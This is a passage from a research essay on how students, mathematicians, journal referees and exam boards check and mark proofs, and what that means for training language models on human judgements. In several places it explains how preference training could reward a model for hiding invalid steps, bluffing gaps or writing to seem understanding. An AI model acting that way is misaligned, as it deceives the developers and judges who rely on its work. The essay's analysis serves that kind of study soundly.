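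The students who were most successful at writing proofs used everyday language. So the preference for algebra reflected what students thought teachers wanted, which wasn't a good guide to what worked. People who label preference pairs for a company could make a similar choice if they try to predict which response the company would consider better. They could favour the more formal-looking response even if they found the other more convincing.

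The wording of the question can also affect how people judge an argument. Mejía-Ramos and Inglis, in *Semantic contamination and mathematical proof*, argue that students may hold two conflicting ideas of proof, one concerned with validity and the other with conviction. In their experiments, asking whether an argument was "a proof" tended to elicit judgements of validity, while asking whether it "proved" the claim tended to elicit judgements of how convincing it was. The same reader can therefore accept that an argument "proves" a claim but deny that it is "a proof". Asking judges to choose the more "convincing" solution invites judgements of conviction, which are less useful than judgements of validity for detecting invalid reasoning.

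Mathematics also impresses people where it has no function. In a 2012 experiment, Kimmo Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of research described in two abstracts, one from anthropology and one from sociology. Eriksson added a sentence containing an equation to one of them. The sentence came from an unrelated paper and made no sense in context, but participants on average rated the research higher when it was included. People with degrees in mathematics, science or technology didn't show this effect. Their background may have helped them recognise the equation as nonsense, or made equations less impressive to them. Eriksson asked about quality, so the experiment shows that irrelevant mathematics can raise a rating, but not that it makes people accept a particular invalid step.

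### Strong students and invalid deductions

Learners may accept invalid arguments because they don't know what a proof is. Some think a few examples can establish a general claim. If that is the reason, teaching them what a proof is should help, and a company could solve much of the problem by recruiting people with more mathematical education.

Evidence from stronger students counts against this explanation. In a 2010 study described by Inglis and Alcock, Weber asked successful undergraduates to evaluate arguments. Few thought that examples could amount to a valid proof, but many judged invalid deductive arguments to be valid. Weber concluded that the students mostly understood that a proof had to be deductive, and that their main difficulty was checking the deductions. Stavrou, in *Common Errors and Misconceptions in Mathematical Proving by Education Undergraduates*, cites a 2010 study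 by Pfeiffer in which many first-year undergraduates also recognised that examples were not enough.

An argument from examples is easy to recognise as invalid because the whole approach is wrong, but an invalid deduction can use the right approach, define its variables properly and fail in a single step. A model that has learned to imitate mathematical writing will usually avoid arguing from examples, so its errors are more likely to be the invalid deductions that good students miss.

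A test that Weber designed gives some idea of how these students felt about the arguments. In the Assessment and Evaluation Center for Inquiry-Based Learning in Mathematics' *Validation of Mathematical Proofs* (2009), a research group at the University of Colorado describes giving it to 24 number theory students, 14 in inquiry-based courses and 10 in other courses. The students rated ten arguments from 1 to 5 on several qualities, although three in the other courses didn't complete all ten.

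| Average rating | Inquiry-based: valid | Inquiry-based: invalid | Other courses: valid | Other courses: invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Conviction | 4.3 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Explanatory power | 4.0 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 3.4 |

Students thought they understood the invalid arguments about as well as the valid ones, and those in other courses reported understanding the invalid ones slightly better. These ratings could be accurate, because someone can fully understand an argument and know what is wrong with it. But they mean a judge's rating of clarity or ease of understanding carries almost no information about validity.

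Students' ratings of how convincing they found the arguments were more useful. Students in the inquiry-based courses rated the invalid arguments 1.3 points less convincing than the valid ones, and students in the other courses rated them 0.6 points less convincing. Both groups still found the invalid arguments fairly convincing. The averages may also overstate how well students caught bad deductions, because at least one of the invalid arguments relied on a picture instead of a deduction, and both groups recognised that it wasn't a proof.

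The students were volunteers and good at mathematics, so the difference between the two kinds of course could easily come from who took part. Most of the evidence about learners has this weakness, though Healy and Hoyles's survey of nearly 2,500 students is an exception. The Seldens studied eight students, Alcock and Weber studied 13, Knuth studied 16 teachers, and the Colorado group studied 24 students. Samples this small can show that capable people make a certain kind of mistake, but a false acceptance rate estimated from them would be very unreliable.

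### When the conclusion is believable

Readers of a proof often know that its conclusion is true before they begin. The Seldens had asked their students to try examples of the theorem and say whether it seemed true. Psychologists have shown that such knowledge affects how people judge validity. This effect, called belief bias, is the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable, whether or not the conclusion follows.

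Evans, Barston and Pollard published the standard demonstration in 1983, using syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. One of their invalid examples says that no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the premises allow every addictive thing to be an expensive cigarette. Another example with the same form says that no millionaires are hard workers and some rich people are hard workers, so some millionaires are not rich people. The flaw is much easier to suspect in this example because the conclusion is obviously false.

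The participants' instructions were to accept a conclusion only if it followed from the premises. Across three experiments, they accepted the following shares:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

People accepted seven in ten of the invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable. They also rejected 44% of the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, so belief bias causes both kinds of judging error. But for a judge who sees only responses with the right answer, the believable conclusions are the relevant case, and nearly all the mistakes there were false acceptances.

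These figures have two possible explanations. A believable conclusion might make people worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones, perhaps because they stop checking once they see a conclusion they agree with. Or it might make them more willing to accept any argument, valid or not. The table seems to favour the first explanation, since people accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones by 18 points when the conclusion was believable and by 46 points when it wasn't.

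Dube, Rotello and Heit challenged that reading in 2010. They argued that the difference between two acceptance rates is a poor measure of how well people tell valid arguments from invalid ones, because it can shrink as both rates approach 100% even when that ability hasn't changed. They asked people how confident they were in their verdicts and used the answers to separate this ability from willingness to accept an argument. Believability mainly changed willingness. In 2018, Trippas and colleagues reanalysed 22 studies of this kind, with 993 participants, and found no general effect of believability on the ability to tell valid from invalid arguments, although the effect depended on the individual.

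The dispute matters for how developers collect judgements. If a believable conclusion only makes people more willing to accept an argument, it should do the most damage when a judge passes or fails one response at a time. A judge who compares two arguments for the same conclusion would be equally generous to both, so the generosity would cancel out, as the reward for a right conclusion did in the Bradley–Terry formula. But if the judge stops checking on seeing a familiar conclusion, side-by-side comparison wouldn't help, because the judge would have to choose between the arguments on other grounds, such as how well each is written.

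Nobody has shown that the figures for syllogisms carry over to mathematical proofs. The Seldens used only a true theorem, so we can't tell from their study how much the students' belief in it contributed to the false acceptances. A simple test would be to give half of the students the version with 4 in place of 3. Its last line is false, and a student who tried *n* = 2 would have a reason to look for the gap.

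### Students judging a model's solutions

These studies used arguments written by people. In *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) asked 38 engineering students at Duke University to judge solutions by GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Each student saw four multiple-choice questions, two on mechanics and two on electricity and magnetism, along with the model's answer to each and a brief explanation. Two of the answers were wrong.

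The students accepted wrong solutions in only 6 out of 76 cases (7.9%), but rejected correct ones in 16 out of 76 (21.1%). Twelve of those 16 rejections were on a single question, so the rejection rate depends heavily on which questions the researchers chose. (The paper includes a sentence stating that students were less accurate on the wrong solutions, but its figures show the opposite.) Most students reported high confidence in their verdicts, whether or not those verdicts were right.

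This is the reverse of the Seldens' result, in which every wrong first verdict was a false acceptance. The engineering students had reason to be suspicious, because the survey had just asked how confident they were in detecting a model's errors. They might be more trusting in ordinary use. Deutsch and Oca cite a study by Kabir and colleagues in which participants missed the errors in programming answers in nearly 40% of cases.

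More frequent AI users tended to judge fewer of the four solutions correctly, with a modest correlation of −0.36. Deutsch and Oca interpret this as a weaker ability to detect the model's mistakes. But their score counts all four verdicts, and most of the wrong verdicts were rejections of correct solutions. Frequent users could have been more easily fooled or too suspicious, perhaps because they had seen more of a model's mistakes. The correlation is consistent with both explanations. Each student also judged only four solutions, so one different verdict changes a score by 25 percentage points.

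Both flawed solutions also had wrong answers, which made them easier to catch than a flawed solution with the right answer would be. A student who works out that the answer is B can reject a solution that chooses C without reading the explanation. If the solution had chosen B for a bad reason, the same student would have seen that the answers matched and might not have read any further.

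## How do mathematicians check a proof, and do they agree?

A developer who wants more reliable verdicts than students or teachers give might hire research mathematicians, who are much better at catching clear errors. But mathematicians seldom check a proof as formally as outsiders might imagine, and they often disagree about how much a proof may leave out.

### Eight mathematicians thinking aloud

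Weber had eight mathematics professors at a regional university in the southern United States think aloud as they read number theory arguments. All were active researchers, but none specialised in number theory. Weber presented the first four arguments, which came from the Seldens' study, as students' work and the other four as submissions to a journal. Three of those submissions were valid, and the fourth was an invalid argument that Weber had written as a trap. Only two professors got through all eight arguments in the time allowed.

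Seven of the eight began with the structure of an argument, checking what it assumed and whether a proof could start from there. If the structure was acceptable, they went on to the individual lines. One professor rejected the converse argument at the second line because it assumed the conclusion.

Weber counted 225 times when a professor read a claim that called for a judgement. The professors accepted the claim without comment 122 times, rejected it 20 times and couldn't decide 6 times. The other 77 times, they doubted the claim at first but talked themselves out of their doubts.

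| How the professor settled the doubt | Cases |
|---|---|
| Proved the step | 15 |
| Gave an informal argument from known properties | 33 |
| Worked through one example and saw why it would always work | 7 |
| Looked for a counterexample and found none | 6 |
| Noticed a pattern in several examples | 4 |
| Checked a single example | 2 |
| Something else | 10 |

A proof settled the doubt in only about a fifth of these cases. One claim was that a number leaving remainder 3 when divided by 4 can't be a perfect square. Such a number is odd, so one professor squared a general odd number, 2*k* + 1, got 4(*k*² + *k*) + 1, and saw that the remainder is always 1. Another squared 5, 6, 7 and 8, found only remainders of 0 and 1, then tried 24 and accepted the claim.

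The second professor was arguing from examples, a habit teachers try to train out of students. He said he wouldn't normally do this, but that number theory suited it. Weber suggests that the professors either saw how to turn their examples into a proof or were content with being fairly sure, but we can't tell which from the study.

Weber's trap shows how checking examples could go wrong. It is a purported proof that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, as 5, 13 and 17 do. Suppose there were only finitely many such primes, and let *a* be their product plus 4. Then *a* also leaves remainder 1, and none of those primes divides it. The next step is the claim that every number leaving remainder 1 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1, which would be a contradiction.

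That statement holds for 5, 13, 17 and 25, but it fails for 9, whose only prime factor is 3. The argument fails even in its simplest case, because if 5 were the only prime on the list, *a* would be 5 + 4 = 9. The theorem is true, but all eight professors rejected the argument.

### Where readers look

People who think aloud may leave things out, and talking may change how they read. Inglis and Alcock avoided both problems by recording the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates at Loughborough University in England. Each person judged six arguments: the Seldens' four, Weber's trap and a new one from calculus.

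Students spent 55% of their reading time on formulae and mathematicians spent 45%. Both groups spent about six minutes on the formulae in total, so the difference came from mathematicians spending longer on the words. The words contain most of the logic, such as the assumptions and which steps are supposed to follow from which.

Mathematicians also moved their eyes between lines about 50% more often (79 times per argument, compared with 53), and most of the extra movements were between consecutive lines. Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were noticing where a step needed a warrant, inferring it and evaluating it.

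How much work the reader has to do depends on what the author has written down. Weber's trap includes its false warrant, so the reader only has to evaluate it. If the argument had contained only "this is a contradiction", the reader would have had to do all three tasks, and some of the professors might have missed the flaw. The reader has to do all three in the Seldens' argument, which jumps from *n*·*n* = 3*x* to "3 divides *n*".

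The professors in Weber's study sometimes justified a step with their own reason instead of working out the author's. Inglis and Alcock point out that this makes sense only for a reader who already believes the step, since rejecting a step because the author's reason is bad requires knowing what that reason was. An expert who reads this way can also repair an argument while reading it. If a model skips a step that it couldn't have justified, and the judge fills it in from memory, training will reward the model for the judge's reasoning.

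To test the idea about warrants, Inglis and Alcock counted how often readers of Weber's trap looked from a line to the one before and back again. Mathematicians did this 14.9 more times at transitions that needed a warrant than at those that didn't, and students did so 5.0 more times. But six of the eight transitions needed a warrant, so if these counts are totals, as they appear to be, anyone who looked back more often at every transition would also show a larger difference. The result is therefore consistent with mathematicians searching for warrants, but doesn't establish that they do.

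Several of Weber's professors said they first read through a proof quickly to get the general idea, but eye-movement recordings contradicted this account of how experts read. A reader who skimmed first would reach the last line early, but the mathematicians recorded first looked at it about halfway through their reading time, on average. One of them told the researchers she usually scanned a proof before reading it closely, but her eye movements showed otherwise.

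Weber and Mejía-Ramos replied that a finer analysis of the same data led to the opposite conclusion. Inglis and Alcock (2013), in *Skimming*, answered that this analysis rested on an invalid assumption. Their later study, *Watching mathematicians read mathematics* (2018), used whole research papers and again found no skimming. Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, found almost no difference between how mathematicians read to check a proof and how they read to understand one. This counts against another possible explanation, that the professors had been describing how they read to understand a proof. A company that based its judges' instructions on how experts say they check proofs could therefore tell the judges to do something that experts don't do.

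### Agreement about errors, disagreement about gaps

Selden and Selden wrote that mathematicians agree to an unusual degree about whether an argument is a proof, and several philosophers have said the same. The two studies support this only for arguments with a clear mistake.

| Argument | Weber's professors who accepted it | Loughborough mathematicians who accepted it | Loughborough students who accepted it |
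|---|---|---|---|
| Odd and even cases (invalid) | 0 of 8 | 0 of 12 | 9 of 18 |
| Converse (invalid) | 0 of 8 | 0 of 12 | 11 of 18 |
| Weber's trap (invalid) | 0 of 8 | 0 of 12 | 8 of 18 |
| The Seldens' valid proof | 7 of 8 | 7 of 12 | 11 of 18 |
| Jump to the conclusion | 2 of 8 | 5 of 12 | 4 of 18 |
| Calculus argument | not used | 6 of 12 | 11 of 18 |

The experts gave 60 verdicts on the first three arguments and never wrongly accepted one, while the students accepted them about half the time. These arguments were short and their mistakes were obvious, so experts would presumably do worse on longer ones.

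Clumsy writing can lead experts to reject an argument whose mathematics works. Five of the 12 Loughborough mathematicians rejected the proof that the Seldens considered valid. Its algebra is right, but the student who wrote it never says that *n* must have the form 3*k* + 1 or 3*k* + 2 before squaring those expressions. One mathematician complained that the ingredients were there but in the wrong order and without enough explanation. The only professor in Weber's study who rejected it also objected to its awkward opening.

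Weber's professors disagreed for a different reason about the argument that jumps to its conclusion. All eight saw that Euclid's lemma would fill the gap, but they didn't know whether the student was allowed to use it. One judged the argument invalid, reasoning that nobody would set this exercise for a class that already had the lemma. Two accepted the argument with reservations, and another said its validity depended on what the student had been taught.

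The calculus argument, which split the Loughborough mathematicians six to six, concerns the integral of 1/*x*. The usual rule for integrating a power of *x* would require dividing by zero here. The argument gets round this by using the rule for nearby powers, with a convenient choice of constant, and then taking a limit:

$$\frac{x^{m}-1}{m} \;\to\; \ln x \quad \text{as } m \to 0$$

The limit is correct. With *x* = 2 and *m* = 0.01, the left side is 0.6956, and ln 2 is 0.6931. But the argument justifies the limit only "by properties of e". One mathematician objected that textbooks often define the logarithm as this very integral, so she couldn't tell what the author was taking as a definition and what they were proving. She still expected the argument could be made to work. Another thought it was probably valid but had many hidden assumptions. The last step also assumes that the limit of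 the integrals equals the integral of the limit, which is true here but needs a reason.

### Missed errors or different standards?

Inglis and Alcock offer two explanations for such splits. Some mathematicians may have missed a problem that others saw, in which case they should agree after a short conversation. Or they may all see the gap but disagree about whether it is acceptable in a proof.

A larger study points to the second explanation. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians to judge an argument from undergraduate calculus, and found substantial disagreement. Applied mathematicians were more likely to accept it than pure mathematicians. The researchers then showed those who had accepted it an objection that other mathematicians had raised. Most kept to their verdict,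 which is hard to explain if they had merely overlooked the problem. (Some may have been reluctant to back down, though the people who had accepted the argument were also the less confident group.)

Weber (2015), in *Proof as a cluster concept in mathematical practice*, asked 108 mathematicians whether the reasoning in each of four published or student-written arguments amounted to a valid proof. He told them to assume that every statement was true and every calculation correct, so that missed errors would not affect their answers. The mathematicians largely agreed about a typical proof, and about a student's attempt to show that odd numbers have odd squares by checking 1, 3 and 5. They disagreed about arguments that had some features of a typical proof but lacked others. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, report a similar pattern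 among 94 mathematicians, who were divided over a visual argument and a computer-assisted one but strongly agreed about proofs that used standard methods.

That consensus doesn't quite settle the question, because the calculus argument also used symbols and ordinary deduction. Mathematicians can agree on which kinds of reasoning a proof may use and still disagree on how many steps it may skip.

The two explanations have different consequences for anyone who treats expert verdicts as the truth. Suppose an argument has a real flaw and each expert has an independent 60% chance of noticing it. A majority of three experts will reject the argument about 65% of the time, but at least one of the three will notice the flaw about 94% of the time. So about 29% of the time, one expert notices the flaw and is outvoted. It would be better to show that expert's objection to the other two and ask them whether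 it is right.

Discussion and larger panels help much less when experts have different standards. If mathematicians in general are evenly split over a gap, the majority verdict of a randomly chosen panel is equally likely to go either way, whether the panel has three members or thirty-one. A panel with more applied mathematicians would probably pass more arguments, and a model trained on its verdicts would learn to leave out more steps. In this case, the judges need to know who the proof is for and which results it may use without proof. Weber's professors asked for this information.

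### Does it matter who wrote the proof?

Six of Weber's eight professors said they would check a student's proof differently from a mathematician's. Four said they would be more inclined to assume a doubtful step was wrong if a student had written it. One explained that if he gave every student the benefit of the doubt he gave his colleagues, he "would never get done grading". They said this in interviews, and the dispute over skimming is a reason not to take such answers at face value.

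Davies, Miller and Infante (2021), in *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, gave nine mathematicians three proofs with small omissions and said a colleague had presented them in a lecture. Later they showed the mathematicians the same proofs and said a student had written them. Most of the mathematicians accepted the proofs as a colleague's work but were more critical of them as a student's. One said she had read the colleague's proof assuming it would be correct. Another thought the omission was good in a textbook because it would make students think.

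Some of this is reasonable, because a lecturer who skips a step can almost certainly fill it in, while a student may not know how. The experiment may also have exaggerated the effect, because the mathematicians always saw the student's version second, when they had had more time to notice what was missing.

Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2009), in *The effect of authority on the persuasiveness of mathematical arguments*, compared arguments attributed to an expert mathematician with the same arguments given anonymously. In some situations, both students and researchers found an argument more persuasive when it carried the expert's name. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos concluded that the name matters only when readers are already unsure about the argument. In a companion paper, *On the persuasiveness of visual arguments in mathematics* (2009), they found that mathematicians were more persuaded by a picture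 when text described it.

None of these experiments used text written by a model. But a judge reading a model's proof has to decide, knowingly or not, whether to fill in the gaps, as they would for a colleague, or object to them, as they would for a student. Current models write much more like colleagues. If judges give them the benefit of the doubt for that reason, they will do so at the steps they are least sure about, which are the ones that most need checking.

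### How referees become convinced

Mathematicians do their most careful checking as referees for journals. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2023) interviewed 87 journal editors and 8 people who worked for publishers, and collected about 100 technical referee reports. The editors said refereeing a paper usually took them eight to ten hours, and sometimes weeks. Most papers have only one referee, because the work is too demanding to duplicate.

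Even so, many of the editors said they don't check every line. They look for the places where the difficulty must lie, which they often know from having tried the problem themselves. One described opening a 70-page paper at page 37 because "this is where the action has to be". They also look closely at anything suspicious, such as a strong result from a method that seems too weak to prove it. They tend to skip whatever looks plausible, and they trust known authors more, at least within those authors' specialities. One read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully and "simply believed the second part".

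Referees seldom find an outright mistake. Much more often they find a step they can't follow, and they may not know whether the fault is in the proof or in themselves. One editor described the typical problem as a place where the argument gets from one line to the next "by a miracle". Usually the author can supply the missing reasoning. Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, easily answered most of his referee Nick Katz's questions about the proof, but one exposed a fundamental flaw that Katz had missed when he heard Wiles lecture on the same material. In a few cases the author and the referee never agree, because the author can't convince the referee and the referee can't find a definite error.

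This way of checking suits authors who are trying to be right and who will lose their reputation if they aren't. Their mistakes tend to be in the hard parts of the problem, which is where referees look. But when training rewards a model for satisfying judges, the flaws that survive will tend to be in the parts that judges find plausible enough to skip.

Mathematicians also don't treat a referee's approval as final. In Weber's 2015 survey, they imagined hearing from a respected colleague that someone had proved a conjecture in their field. On average, they gave an 81% chance that reading the proof would make them certain of the result. Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2014) argue that some mathematicians become highly convinced by examples or authority, and are sometimes not fully convinced by proofs they have read. Greiffenhagen's editors said that serious mistakes usually come to light when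 someone tries to use a result, and that a mistake in a paper nobody uses may remain there. A verdict in a training set doesn't get this second test, because nobody builds on the response.

### Experts checking AI-written proofs

Scientific American describes a test of AI systems in which a team collected problems from mathematicians in many fields and paid experts to grade the systems' solutions. The graders met at Harvard for two days to do work that normally takes half a year or more for a single proof. One person involved called grading an AI-generated solution "kind of a painful, thankless task".

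The team counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix, the standard that journals call "accept with minor revisions". This is a sensible way to test whether a model has essentially solved a problem, but it doesn't require every step to follow, so some of the passing proofs may be invalid as written. If the same standard decided rewards in training, a proof with a small gap would get as much credit as a complete one. Some solutions were also borderline, and the graders had to decide whether a flaw was easy to fix. An expert has to work out the repair to decide this, so the grade depends partly on the expert's skill at repairing proofs.

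## What does mathematics marking teach about scoring reasoning?

The experts who graded AI-written proofs had to decide how to score a proof with a small gap. School and university examiners make the same decision on thousands of scripts a year, and they write rules so that different markers give similar scores. Some of these rules reward valid reasoning well, but others suit student exams and would teach a language model bad habits.

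A marker using an analytic rubric gives points for separate elements and adds them up, while a marker using a holistic rubric chooses one overall level. Westmont College's *Reasoning Abstractly rubric* is holistic. Its top level is for a clearly valid proof, the next for a proof that would be valid except for a few minor errors, the third for a proof with substantial or numerous errors, and the lowest for no proof at all. The level depends only on validity, but markers have to decide which errors are minor.

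An analytic rubric splits a grade into separate scores, and validity can end up as a small part of the total. The beginners' rubric in SUNY Geneseo's *ProofSpace* (2019) has six categories worth two points each, and only one of them is mathematical correctness. A proof that lost both correctness points and nothing else would score 10 out of 12, although a proof with a serious error would probably lose points in other categories too. The version for later units gives mathematical content four of its eight points. The University of Central Arkansas' *Grading proofs* (2016) similarly raises the weight of correctness from 20% in an introductory class to 60% afterwards.

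The beginners' weights make sense in a course that teaches students to write mathematics. A developer who copied them would mostly reward presentation, which current models already do well.

### Method marks and accuracy marks

British school examinations separate the method from the answer. In Edexcel's *A Level Pure Mathematics* (2026), a mark scheme for an exam that students usually take at 18, a method mark is for "knowing a method and attempting to apply it". Students can earn an accuracy mark only if they have already earned the relevant method marks. A right number at the end of a wrong method therefore earns neither. (A third type, the B mark, doesn't depend on a method mark.)

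Examiners also give credit for good reasoning from a wrong number. In one question in AQA's *A-level Mathematics 7357/2 Paper 2 Mark scheme* (2023), a swimmer does 10 lengths of a 25-metre pool on the first day and adds four lengths each day after that. Students work out that he needs to train for 29 days, then test a coach's claim by comparing his total distance, 47,850 metres, with 50,000. A student who wrongly found 28 days gets a total of 44,800 metres. That student loses one of the three marks, for accuracy, but can still earn the other two, for the method and the comparison, while a program that checked only the total would give no marks.

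The rules about missing working are less suitable for training. Pearson Edexcel's *Mark Scheme (Results)* (2025) for the Advanced Extension Award, a harder paper for strong A-level students, normally gives full marks for a correct answer with no working. It gives no marks if the working makes clear that the student reached the correct answer by an incorrect method. A student who gets 1/4 from 16/64 by striking out the sixes would therefore get no marks if they showed that step, but would normally get full marks if they did it mentally and wrote only the answer. Training a model under both rules would reward it for hiding its bad methods.

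AQA limits this problem. Its A-level examiners give full marks to a bare answer if students could reasonably get it without written working and a wrong method would be very unlikely to produce it. They also do this when the question only asks for a result or a permitted calculator can solve it directly. Otherwise, they give no marks without evidence of a correct method. The *Mark Scheme* (2024) from OCR, another English exam board, has a label for questions that instruct students to show detailed reasoning, and an abbreviation for marks that depend on having no wrong working.

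Even so, examiners often infer a method they can't see. In AQA's *Mark Scheme* (2024) for GCSE mathematics, which students take at about 16, an accuracy mark follows from a correct method, but the examiner doesn't always need to see it. Inferring a correct method from a right answer is usually fair for a 16-year-old, but much less safe for a model whose training has rewarded right answers however it reached them.

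### When the question gives the answer

In a "show that" question, students know the conclusion from the start, so examiners give all the marks for the argument. One question on AQA's 2023 paper asks students to prove an identity, where cosec θ means 1/sin θ:

$$\frac{1}{1-\cos\theta}+\frac{1}{1+\cos\theta}=\frac{2}{1-\cos^2\theta}=\frac{2}{\sin^2\theta}=2\,\mathrm{cosec}^2\theta$$

The question carries four marks: one for recalling what cosec means, one for recalling that sin²θ + cos²θ = 1, one for combining the fractions and one for completing the argument. A student who did the first three and then bluffed the connection between them would still get three marks.

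In another question, on inverse functions, the student earns the final mark only by completing the argument "with no incorrect steps". This is close to a test of validity, but it applies to only one of the three marks.

Several questions also require students to show an intermediate line. In one on motion, students substitute numbers into an equation and must show at least one more step before writing the value they were given, *k* = 1/3, so that they can't copy the answer straight from the question. A human examiner will also notice whether the extra line makes sense, while a grader that checked only that a line was present would accept almost anything.

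### One flawed proof under three schemes

Pearson Edexcel's 2025 paper asks students to prove that √5 can't equal *a* + *b*√7 when *a* is rational and *b* is an integer. A student might write this:

Suppose √5 = *a* + *b*√7. Squaring both sides and rearranging gives

$$5=a^2+2ab\sqrt7+7b^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \sqrt7=\frac{5-a^2-7b^2}{2ab}$$

The right-hand side is rational, but √7 is irrational. This is a contradiction, so no such *a* and *b* exist.

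The conclusion is true, but the solution divides by 2*ab* without showing that *a* and *b* are both nonzero. Two short arguments would show this. If *b* is 0, then √5 equals the rational number *a*, which is impossible. If *a* is 0, then 5 = 7*b*², which no integer satisfies.

The gap matters because the same argument would also seem to prove something false. If we replace 5 with 28, every line of the student's solution reads just as well, and the conclusion becomes that √28 can't equal *a* + *b*√7. But √28 is 2√7, so *a* = 0 and *b* = 2 work. The missing case is the only place where the proof would use a fact about 5 that isn't true of 28.

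An answer-led scheme gives this solution all five marks because its conclusion is right. Pearson Edexcel's scheme is additive, with one mark each for setting up the contradiction, squaring, dealing with the zero cases, isolating √7 and drawing the conclusion. The solution gets four because it omits the zero cases, and the examiners noted that "4/5 is likely" for students who do this. A hypothetical third scheme uses the same five marks but caps the total at two if the argument has a fatal gap, meaning here that the same steps would also prove something false.

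| Solution | Answer-led | Additive | Capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete proof | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Proof with the zero cases missing | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Student sets up and squares, then stops | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Four out of five is a reasonable exam mark, because the student found the main idea and the examiner wants to know what the student can do. But if that mark is used as a reward for a model, an invalid proof gets 80% of the reward for a valid one. The cap lowers this to 40%, the same reward as for honestly stopping after squaring. To make bluffing score lower than stopping, the cap would have to be below two marks.

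The additive scheme also withholds the final mark for false statements in the body of the proof, such as "2*ab* is an integer". This error can be harmless, because the proof needs only 2*ab* to be rational, but the penalty would be the same single mark as for the omission that makes the whole argument fail.

### The Olympiad's seven points

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students, scores each solution from 0 to 7. The leaders of the national teams agree on the marking schemes before marking begins. Each team's leaders then assess their own students' scripts, as do coordinators appointed by the host country, and the two sides meet to agree on a score. If they can't, senior coordinators get involved, and the leaders as a group can make the final decision.

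The team leaders have a reason to look for credit, and the coordinators have to treat every country alike. When the two sides disagree, they have to discuss the mathematics in the script rather than average their scores, which would hide the disagreement. This takes so much expert time that few companies could do it for every response in a training run.

Researchers have also used this scale to score proofs written by models. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, collected 435 model-written solutions to 145 problems from six sources, including the IMO and the undergraduate Putnam competition. A language model drafted a marking scheme for each problem, and experts checked it before scoring the solutions. Ma and colleagues used written schemes because they considered partial credit highly subjective and inconsistent without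 them.

Their example scheme combines all the devices discussed so far, with checkpoints that add points, caps for particular flaws and a list of things that earn nothing. The list helps against padding, since a model can always restate the problem or add a correct but irrelevant fact. Ma and colleagues explain that the experts used the schemes as a reference rather than a rigid checklist, so they had some freedom when a solution took an unexpected route.

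### How far do lecturers differ?

University lecturers often mark proofs without a detailed scheme. In *Mathematics Professors' Evaluation of Students' Proofs*, Moore (2016) had four professors score six undergraduate proofs out of 10. In a second interview, they read each other's marks and comments, reconsidered three of the proofs and scored a seventh. For five of the seven proofs, the scores differed by at least three points.

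For training, this is a lot of noise. If scores are normally distributed, a three-point range among four markers suggests a standard deviation of about 1.5. If two proofs deserve scores one point apart and a different professor marks each, the worse proof would score higher about 31% of the time. Four professors are too few for a precise estimate, but developers who combine scores from different annotators should expect some of their preference labels to be backwards.

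In an earlier poster, *When Mathematicians Grade Proofs, Why Don’t They Agree?* (2014), Moore gave four reasons for the spread in scores: mistakes in marking, the professor's general attitude to grading, judgements about how serious an error was and how well the student understood, and the context. So two professors can find the same error and still take off different numbers of points.

The nine mathematicians whom Davies and colleagues studied also gave marks out of ten, which Miller, Infante and Weber (2018) had analysed first. The mathematicians marked a complete version of each proof and one with details missing. The supposed author of a proof often affected its mark as well as the verdict.

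How the mathematicians treated a gap depended on the purpose of the exercise. One would deduct points for an unexplained step if the course required students to show even easy steps, but would accept "serious gaps" in an advanced course if the student had the right idea. Three said they would mark homework more strictly than exams, where students have little time. That reason for leniency doesn't apply to a model unless the developer has limited the length of its responses.

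Another mathematician wasn't bothered by a jump from "*n*² is even" to "*n* is even", because she thought that a student who had written the rest "wouldn't say it without understanding it". In many of these judgements, the marker treats the text as evidence of what the student understands and fills small gaps accordingly. Preference training weakens that evidence, because a model can learn to write whatever makes markers believe it understands.

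Some lecturers make the repair an official part of marking. In *How Are Proofs Graded?*, Mark Criley of Illinois Wesleyan University describes first deleting the incorrect or unnecessary steps in a flawed proof. But if the proof needs a step that the student has justified wrongly, Criley keeps the step, corrects the justification, and gives at least half credit for the step. This is generous and probably good for students, who learn which parts they got right. Used in training, this scheme would reward a model for giving the right next statement even when its justification was false.

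### Separate scores for validity and style

Moore's professors agreed that logical correctness, clarity, fluency and evidence of understanding were the most important features of a well-written proof. They differed in how much attention they gave to notation, layout, grammar and punctuation, but all gave these features little weight in the score. That is encouraging, because polish does less to raise a score when the judge gives such features little weight. But the finding rests partly on what the professors told an interviewer, and good writing can influence people who don't intend to reward it.

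One remedy is to score style separately. For a university course in discrete mathematics, Brown and Michel (2010), in *Assessing Proofs with Rubrics*, designed a rubric with separate scores for validity, readability and fluency. Validity means the correctness of calculations and deductions, readability means how easily someone can read the solution, and fluency means how well the student uses technical ideas and notation. (Elsewhere in this discussion, fluency also includes readability and a confident tone.) They wanted marking to be quick and consistent enough for an undergraduate assistant to do, and they trained the markers first.

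Separate scores preserve information that a single preference label loses. Suppose one proof gets 1 for validity, 5 for readability and 5 for fluency, while another gets 5, 3 and 3. Both total 11, so a reward model trained on totals would treat them as equally good. A developer with the separate scores could choose the valid one and use readability only to break ties. But the separate scores may not be independent. A marker who enjoyed reading the first proof might have given it 3 for validity instead of 1, without noticing that the enjoyment had raised the score.

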